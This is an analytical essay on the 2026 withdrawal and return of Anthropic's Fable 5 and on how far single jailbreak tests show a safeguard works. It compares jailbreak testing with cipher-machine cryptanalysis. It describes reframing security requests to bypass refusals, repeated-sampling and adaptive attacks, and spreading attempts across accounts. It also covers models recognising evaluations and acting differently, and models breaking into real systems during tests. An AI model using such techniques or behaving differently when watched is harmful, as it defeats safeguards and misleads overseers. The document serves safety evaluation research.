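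These results are good evidence that Fable 5 was much harder to misuse than earlier models, but weaker evidence that it had no universal jailbreak. By the same calculation as for Anthropic's 2025 bounty, they do not rule out a rate of about one universal jailbreak every 330 hours. A thousand customers probing the model could match the hours spent in Fable 5's bounty in a single evening. That bounty had also found two narrow jailbreaks before the model went on sale.

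### The order of 12 June

The fullest account of the withdrawal, Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), relies mostly on unnamed sources. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share its researchers' report. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat without giving details.

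At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or giving access to any foreign national, including its own employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

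### What the Amazon researchers found

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, seems to have been the only outside expert to read Amazon's report before the order. Anthropic had sent it to her and asked for her opinion. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly recorded flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it directly to look for security problems but helped when they presented the work as ordinary programming. They then turned its answers into test scripts by hand, in several steps.

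Anthropic confirmed that the model had identified a number of vulnerabilities and had written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The company then tried the same work on other models. Several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on writing the exploit code could do so, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

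Moussouris denies that the technique bypassed the safeguards. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she argues that a model must help with this work to be useful to them. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the technique easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk from attackers who used it.

Other security experts agreed with her about the order. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against it, which nearly 150 security leaders had signed when Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he said that nobody could give Fable 5 an entire large system, such as the Linux kernel, and have it find every flaw, and that only the Mythos models could turn demonstrations like Amazon's into complete automated attacks.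 But Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so their signatures are better evidence of how much they valued the model than of what the researchers had found.

Her own claim that there was no bypass goes too far. Fable 5 refused the task when the researchers asked one way and did it when they asked another way, so they did get past a block. The disagreement is about whether the block should have been there. In the list of uses that Anthropic published after the model's return, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find counts as lower-risk. Developing exploits counts as higher-risk, and the company wants Fable 5's classifiers to stop it. Anthropic called the whole finding borderline, which fits the vulnerabilities better than the exploit demonstration, although a defender may need such a demonstration to check a repair. The company's statement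 of 12 June mentioned only the vulnerabilities.

### What else the government knew

Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason than the jailbreak. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, he cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. This helps explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had already lifted many of Fable 5's safeguards for Mythos 5's users, so a way past them gave those users nothing new. At least part of the government's concern must have been about who could reach the underlying model.

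Officials also had evidence of what that model could do. According to Defense One (2026), Senator Mark Warner said the head of the National Security Agency had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached 'almost all' NSA classified systems* reports that the break-ins took place in a controlled security evaluation. Warner's account is second-hand, and it concerns the model's abilities rather than Fable 5's safeguards. But if it is roughly right, officials had good reason to demand stronger evidence for these safeguards than for a weaker model's, and to treat a small bypass as a warning.

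Anthropic's main objection, in its statement of 12 June, was that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This partly answers the objection, because the standard would apply only to models at that level or above, though other companies would presumably reach it before long.

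Anthropic's conduct also counted against it. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access, instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says Amazon had reportedly gone to Anthropic first, so the company may have had some time to act. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a munition.

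Critics suspected other motives. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. Warner questioned whether "objective national security concerns" were behind the order, CyberScoop reported. Outsiders could not easily judge this because they had neither Amazon's report nor the government's analysis. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, though it had also seen a report it believed was the basis for the order. In 1933, by contrast, Birkhahn could check the Army's solution on a Kryha machine.

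### From one bypass to a failed safeguard

A single successful attack can refute a claim about a safeguard only if it contradicts that claim. Anthropic had aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to produce, and had not promised that Fable 5 would resist all of them. Amazon's technique was easy to produce, but as far as anyone has shown it was also narrow. To refute Anthropic's position, the researchers would have needed to unlock a wide range of prohibited tasks, or perhaps one task that only a Mythos model could do.

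The officials could have made a better argument. If a simple technique worked within days of the launch, the earlier testers may have been looking in the wrong places, and somebody else might soon find something worse. The strength of this argument depends on how long Amazon had searched. Its researchers tested Mythos as well as Fable 5, so they may have started before the public release. Testers could also have tried to adapt Amazon's technique to tasks that weaker models can't do. A success would have justified the order far better than the original finding did, and repeated failures by skilled people would have supported Anthropic.

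The Army used its single result in 1933 more cautiously, to confirm a judgement it had already reached on paper. That result also counted against the machine whichever key the user chose. In June 2026 the single result conflicted with the earlier evidence. The government had helped to test Fable 5 before the launch and, according to a source close to the company, had not objected to its release. Amazon's finding had to outweigh thousands of hours of testing, but it demonstrated only some known and planted flaws and one piece of exploit code.

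### What "over 99 per cent" covers

Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the finding with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour Amazon had described. On 30 June, the company announced that the classifier blocked "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99 per cent of cases. It said the model might still give some information in a very small share of cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

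The announcement doesn't give the number of cases, how much they varied, or how often the old classifier had blocked the technique. About 300 randomly chosen cases, all blocked, would be enough to support a figure of 99 per cent, but they would all come from a technique Anthropic had just trained the classifier to stop. The figure is a reasonable check that the repair worked, and Anthropic could usefully repeat the test on every later version. But it provides very little evidence about other techniques, or about what would happen if Amazon's researchers adapted theirs to the new classifier.

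The Kryha's makers could have offered a similar fix by forbidding the two alphabets and the wheel position that Birkhahn had used. Messages enciphered with other settings would have been just as easy to solve. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because a classifier aimed at a kind of behaviour should stop more than one exact wording. How much more would have to be tested, because the 99 per cent figure doesn't measure it.

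The blocked requests also go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and write the same demonstration, so an attacker stopped by the new classifier would probably have received much the same help anyway. If the finding was harmless, as Anthropic said, blocking it made the public very little safer. But if the technique could lead to something worse, the repair mattered a great deal, and one percentage on the original technique was too little evidence that it was adequate.

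The government had other evidence by then. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both "extraordinarily strong". That praise can't explain why Fable 5 was unacceptable on 12 June and acceptable on 30 June, since it applies to both versions. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick attributes the decision to a different assessment, in which the Commerce Department's export control bureau evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models.

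Lutnick also had new promises from Anthropic. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, who covered his letter lifting the controls, report that the company agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to tell it about any malicious activity. DW reports that Anthropic also committed to detecting and addressing security risks proactively. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. During the ban, a source familiar with the administration's thinking had suggested, in a news report that Willison quoted, that the outcome might simply depend on an "attitude fix". The new promises may well have mattered more to officials than the classifier did.

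### The cost to ordinary users

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. Moussouris had warned that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was probably too pessimistic about blocking this technique, but right about the effect on defenders. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* points out that users had already found the first version too restrictive. At launch, however, the safeguards sent requests to the older model in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

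Even a small increase in wrong refusals can affect many more people than the attack does. Suppose the new classifier wrongly blocks one extra coding request in 200, and one request in 100,000 comes from an attacker using Amazon's technique. With these invented figures, the classifier would block about 500 honest requests for every malicious one. A developer might accept that ratio to stop a serious attack, but it is harder to defend when the attacker can get the same answer from a weaker model.

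The broad blocks were partly temporary. At launch, Anthropic's separate safeguards for biology had blocked almost all biology questions. In August, Anthropic changed these safeguards and cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic reports that the safeguards on the later Fable 5.1 wrongly block fewer requests than those on Fable 5 did at launch, but it still chose a wider safety margin for computer security because the newer model was better at hacking.

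### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Officials and Anthropic had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. This had also made it hard to settle the launch-week dispute with a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with a high-risk activity. It added that some of Pliny's examples had not come from Fable 5.

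After the ban, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on one vulnerability | It works on many kinds of target or task |
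| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The total gives one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the reviewers stop there and assign CJS-0. Otherwise they may not lower the calculated level, but they may raise it, for example if a narrow technique had revealed a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

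One of Anthropic's worked examples concerns Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a widely used piece of logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so getting a model to find it today adds no capability and the level falls to CJS-0.

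By the same reasoning, Amazon's finding would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. The technique's ease of use would make no difference, because the scoring would stop at the first axis. This is a sensible way to judge the harm from the outputs Amazon obtained, but it is less helpful for judging whether the same technique could unlock something worse, which was the more reasonable fear in June. Reviewers could raise the level at their discretion, but they would need further attacks on the model to know whether they should.

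Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools could also hide a weakness that several models share. If three companies release equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, each can say that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing to what the other two provide. All three jailbreaks might score zero, even though attackers have gained a great deal from the three releases together. The score also depends on who chooses the models for comparison and runs the tests. Anthropic did both for Amazon's finding. If governments are to use the scale when deciding whether to withdraw a model, an outside tester should do both.

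## Where the comparison between cipher machine and AI model fails

A list of forbidden requests that people may attack however they like would repair premise 2 of the argument from precedent. The argument would still need premise 3, that ciphers and safeguards are alike in the respects that matter. Both must withstand an opponent who may know the design and will look for its weakest point. But they also differ a great deal, and most of the differences make a single fixed test less useful for a model than for a cipher machine, though a few make it more useful.

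### One message and many queries

Friedman's team could not run any text through Birkhahn's machine, but they didn't need to, because they could test their guesses on the message itself. When Callimahos repeated the solution, he could do all his trials on one sheet of ciphertext.

A prompt sent once to a model is only one trial. The tester gets one answer, usually a refusal, and can't try other prompts on paper. An attacker with an account can send another prompt and use the first refusal to decide what to change.

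In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, four Anthropic researchers (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology requests on three Claude models and measured how often they got past the company's latest classifier. Nearly all of the jailbreaks were templates that bounty participants, professional red-teamers or academics had devised earlier, and most of these hardly ever got through. But Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that develops its prompts by querying the guarded system many times, got past the classifier on 92 to 100 per cent of the requests, depending on the model.

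Feedback may not explain the whole gap, because Anthropic had received many of the templates through its own bounty and could have trained the classifier to stop them. Even so, a tester who picked one template at random would probably have recorded a pass for a classifier that a persistent attacker could get past almost every time. Because attackers can query a model, a pass on one fixed prompt is much weaker evidence of security than a failure by Friedman's team to solve the Kryha message would have been.

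### Ten thousand attempts

An attacker can also succeed without learning anything from the refusals. If each attempt has the same chance p of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

In the Italian lab's study, fixed templates worked on Fable 5 in 0.04 per cent of attempts, so p is 0.0004. A tester who sends one such prompt will record a pass 2,499 times out of 2,500. An attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has a 98 per cent chance of at least one success:

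```
1 − (1 − 0.0004)^10,000 = 0.98
```

A program that sends one prompt every ten seconds would need about 28 hours.

Random guessing is useless against the Kryha, because someone who tried 10,000 of its roughly 10^53 keys would have around a 1 in 10^49 chance of success. An analyst had to find a weakness in the cipher to break it, but an attacker may beat a model just by trying many times. A very low success rate on a fixed test is therefore much less reassuring for a model than for the Kryha.

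The 98 per cent figure depends on every attempt having the same chance of success, but real requests vary a lot. The 0.04 per cent rate is an average over thousands of requests. If every request has a 0.04 per cent chance of getting a harmful answer on each attempt, nearly all will get one within 10,000 attempts. But the average would be the same if one request in 2,500 always worked and the rest never did, and then repeating a request would make no difference.

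The truth is probably somewhere in between. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that each request has its own chance of success and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. After a large number of attempts N, the share of requests that have never worked is then roughly

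```
constant × N^(−α)
```

A small α means that many requests are extremely hard. With α = 0.4, a value that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, a tenfold increase in attempts leaves about 40 per cent of the remaining requests unbroken. The table shows the share of requests that work at least once under the three assumptions, all with the same average of 0.04 per cent for a single attempt:

| Attempts per request | Same chance for every request | Chances vary, α = 0.4 | One request in 2,500 always works |
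|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 3.9% | 3.7% | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 24% | 0.04% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 62% | 0.04% |

With varying chances, the attacker would need roughly 20 million attempts per request to reach 98 per cent. The simple formula can therefore overstate the danger considerably. But a tester who makes one attempt per request can't tell which column applies, and even with 100 attempts could hardly distinguish the first two.

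Feng and colleagues show that a moderately larger test can be useful. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a naive estimate. The attacks they studied seem to have worked much more often than once in 2,500 attempts, so their method may need more data for a very robust model. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

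*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) questions whether the share of unbroken requests follows this simple law. Biroli made up to 10,000 attempts per request on small open-weight models and fitted a different distribution, in which the very hardest requests are rarer. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, his fitted values imply that each attempt succeeded about 1.2 per cent of the time on a typical request, at most about 0.04 per cent on the hardest one in forty, and at least about 39 per cent on the easiest one in forty. He had adjusted the attack to give typical rates of a few per cent, so the spread between requests is more informative than the level. A tester with one request could have drawn any of these and reached a very different verdict on the same model.

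Biroli's model also predicts that safeguards fail faster on the remaining requests as the number of attempts grows. If he is right, a forecast that applies the simpler law to data from a few hundred attempts will overstate a safeguard's strength at 10,000 attempts.

Both methods apply to attackers who send random variations and ignore the replies. If an attacker learns from each reply, the attempts depend on each other, and the rate may climb faster than either method predicts.

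Dependence can also work against the attacker. If a prompt never changes and the model has no randomness, 10,000 attempts are one attempt repeated. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that its own experiment had this problem and that the researchers reran it with the model's randomness turned on. It recommends counting how many of the responses differ as a check. In the corrected runs, between 97 and 100 per cent did.

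### The same prompt, a different answer

With the same key and starting position, the Kryha turned a given message into the same ciphertext every time, so Kumpe had to demonstrate the solution only once. A chat model may refuse a prompt today and answer it tomorrow without any change to the model or the prompt.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often refusal decisions changed between runs that used different random seeds. The rate depended on temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. The average rate was 7.8 per cent at temperature 0, where the model should nearly always choose the most likely word, and 19.4 per cent at temperature 1. A single answer agreed with the verdict from repeated sampling 92.5 per cent of the time overall, and 90.3 per cent at temperature 1.

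The paper recommends at least three samples per prompt. That should be enough to find out what a model usually does, but attackers are interested in the exceptions. Suppose a prompt works 5 per cent of the time. There is an 86 per cent chance that three tries will all fail, and the tester will then correctly report that the model usually refuses. An attacker who sends the same prompt 60 times has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

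A success on the first try is much more informative than a refusal, because randomness in the model's responses makes a single refusal weaker evidence that the safeguard works but barely weakens the evidence from a success that it fails. If the prompt worked less than 5 per cent of the time, the tester would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding on the only attempt. At 95 per cent confidence, the prompt therefore works at least one time in 20, which is enough for a real attacker. This doesn't apply if the tester tried many prompts and reported only the one that worked.

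### What the attacker gets

Friedman's solution worked for the whole message, and his method worked for any key. The solution was also easy to check, because a wrong one would have produced gibberish. A jailbreak may work for only one request, and the model's answer may be wrong in ways the attacker can't see.

The answer may also be worse than the model could normally give, because a complicated jailbreak can make a question harder to read and reason about. Zhu and colleagues measured this loss for their 28 jailbreaks using five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions in biology and related sciences, which let them count correct answers. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

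Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five Claude models, lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its normal score. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7 per cent when it could reason at maximum length. With Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the attack that was best at getting past the classifier, Opus 4.6 lost only 2 per cent.

Across all the models, the loss was 21.8 per cent on the questions that required the most reasoning and 12.0 per cent on those that required the least. Five sets of questions are too few to establish a pattern, but a preliminary experiment supports it. A smaller group of jailbreaks cut Opus 4.6's performance on a longer agentic task by an average of 40 per cent. A jailbroken model may therefore be good at answering a criminal's factual questions but poor at helping with a long project.

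Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on this loss when arguing that a model is safe. That seems right for the strongest models, though the study covers only one company's models and assumes that results from harmless questions would hold for harmful ones.

The War Department could tell that Birkhahn's message had been deciphered because it came out in English, but a model's response may not show on its own whether a jailbreak worked, so somebody has to judge it. In the repetition experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, a check for refusal phrases counted all 50 plain requests as successful jailbreaks, a trained classifier counted 40, and the strictest judge counted only 25. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

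A single success against a model therefore usually proves less than Friedman's did. It shows that one request got through, but testers have to do more work to learn whether the technique is general and the answers are useful. In this respect, a failed fixed test is also less informative for a model than for a cipher machine.

### What the owner of a hosted model can do

Intercepting radio messages leaves no trace, so the senders whose Kryha messages the British read during the war couldn't tell from the traffic that anyone was reading them. If they had found out, they could have stopped using the machine, but they couldn't have recalled the messages they had already sent.

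An attacker who uses a hosted model, which runs on its owner's computers, has to send every attempt to the company that wants to prevent it. The company can log the attempts, limit how many each user makes, close accounts and fix the weakness. If it closes an account after 100 suspicious requests, an attacker with a 0.04 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 3.9 per cent chance of succeeding before losing the account. To make 10,000 attempts, they would need 100 accounts.

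These controls make a low failure rate more tolerable in a hosted model than the formula suggests. So if the controls work, a pass on a fixed test counts for somewhat more, and a failure is less serious.

Logs also let a company look for problems long after they happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts, and when it came across that set in August, it found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

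Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9 per cent, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. It shows that a company with complete records can search hundreds of millions of them but can still overlook a serious incident for months. The transcripts came from the company's own tests and training, so they don't show how well it monitors customers. After months, a criminal would already have copied the model's answer, and the company could not take it back, just as the Kryha's users could not take back a radio message.

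An AI developer can repair a safeguard much faster than a manufacturer could repair a cipher machine already in use. Anthropic trained its new classifier for Fable 5 in about two weeks and could apply it to every user at once. When the Kryha's makers introduced the adjustable wheel, owners of older machines still had the old wheel.

### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model lacks most of these protections. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone can run a copy on their own computer. The developer doesn't see the prompts, so it can't log or limit them, and there is no account to close. The developer can release a repaired version, but the old copies keep working. Users can leave out any separate classifier, and with enough skill they can retrain the model to refuse less.

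Biroli used this freedom to collect 12 million answers from one model. He made 100 variations of each of 400 requests and collected 300 answers to each variation. In most of his experiments he also altered the numerical form of the prompt inside the model, which an ordinary user of a hosted model can't do. A customer who sent millions of harmful requests to a hosted service would risk losing the account on the first day.

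Some protection remains. Refusal training is part of the weights, so it still stops people who don't know how to get round it. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. And many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can monitor their customers.

In one way, an open-weight model resembles the Kryha more closely than a hosted model does, because an attacker can own a copy and study it in private. But a cipher designed on Kerckhoffs's principle stays secure after the machine is captured only because the key is still secret, and a published model has no key. Everything that makes the model refuse is in the file the attacker has downloaded, so a pass on one fixed prompt is even weaker evidence that the safeguard works for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

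### When a result goes out of date

A published file has the advantage of staying the same. If a tester finds that a prompt works on one version, that result will still hold for every unaltered copy in ten years, just as Friedman's solution still applies to every Kryha with the 1924 wheel. A company can alter a hosted model's weights, classifiers or standing instructions at any time and keep the same name.

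*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) points out that testers must repeat a full evaluation for every new configuration. Results can improve or worsen. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. But Fable 5.1 resisted some attacks less well than Fable 5. Each update to a hosted model therefore makes an earlier test result less reliable, until someone repeats the test.

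Repeating everything takes a lot of work, and Helm and colleagues found that a small fixed test can replace some of it. They had the responses of 79 models to 2,622 attack prompts. They treated 50 of the models as already tested and tried to predict how vulnerable the other 29 were from their responses to a few randomly chosen prompts. Their method compares a new model's answers with those of the tested models, on the assumption that models with similar answers are about equally vulnerable.

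With 50 prompts, about 2 per cent of the full set, the method scored 0.94 at identifying the most vulnerable quarter of the models, where guessing scores about 0.25 and perfect selection scores 1. With five prompts, the best version estimated a model's attack success rate with an average error of 10.8 percentage points.

With a simple check for refusal phrases as the judge, even a single prompt gave a better prediction than assuming that a model was as vulnerable as others from the same company. This is the strongest evidence in favour of testing with one prompt. However, on average, only 17 per cent of the weight in that prediction went to whether the jailbreak worked. The rest came from comparing the text of the answer with answers from models that had already been tested thoroughly. The method also predicts how well a model will resist the stored attacks, and an adaptive attacker may do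 much better than those attacks. A single prompt can help a tester decide which model to examine first, but only after a great deal of testing on other models.

### When the model recognises a test

A cipher machine encrypts a test message the same way it encrypts a real one, although the people using it may treat the two differently. The M-94 messages about picric acid and Llangollen, for example, were odd because someone had written them specially for a test. A language model may itself respond differently if the prompt looks like part of an evaluation.

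The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Testers therefore can't assume that a refusal in a test is typical of the model's behaviour elsewhere. Alignment evaluations examine how a model behaves of its own accord, so the figure doesn't show how often the model would recognise a jailbreak test. It also doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result, or that its safeguards would fail in ordinary use.

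There is little public information about the effect on Mythos 5.2. In Anthropic's own audit, 43 per cent of transcripts contained signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced one of its choices. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32 and 36 per cent. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company says almost nothing about whether the influence made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

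Research on open-weight models gives some idea of how much recognising a test might change a model's refusal rate. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, ran 55 adversarial requests 500 times each on one, Qwen3-32B, and used another model to help read its written reasoning. Qwen3-32B refused 34.7 per cent of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, and 79.8 per cent of the time when it mentioned a test of safety.

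A blatantly harmful request might make the model more likely both to mention a test and to refuse, which would produce a gap even if neither influenced the other. Counting every request equally shrinks the gap from 45 to 35 percentage points, so differences between requests seem to explain part of it. Zhuang and Aranguri also found that inserting sentences about testing into the model's reasoning changed its answers. But the paper gives contradictory accounts of the direction of the change, so this experiment doesn't show whether mentioning a test makes the model more likely to refuse. They also chose the 55 requests that produced the most mentions of testing, so the effect on ordinary requests may be smaller.

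Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open-weight models and found a less consistent effect. Twenty-four could tell tests from ordinary use better than chance, but the best scored only 0.714 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Changing how a request was framed made a statistically significant difference in 21 of 140 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about seven at the usual threshold. In the most extreme case, the model complied 30 percentage points more often.

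For jailbreak tests, the problem may be smaller than these figures suggest. A red-teamer and a criminal both want forbidden help, and their prompts can look much the same. If a model refuses because a request resembles a safety test, it will often refuse the criminal too. A test overstates a model's safety only when its prompts are easier to recognise as tests than a real attacker's. That is most likely with well-known prompts that testers have used for years, so recognition probably distorts tests that use a stock fixed prompt the most.
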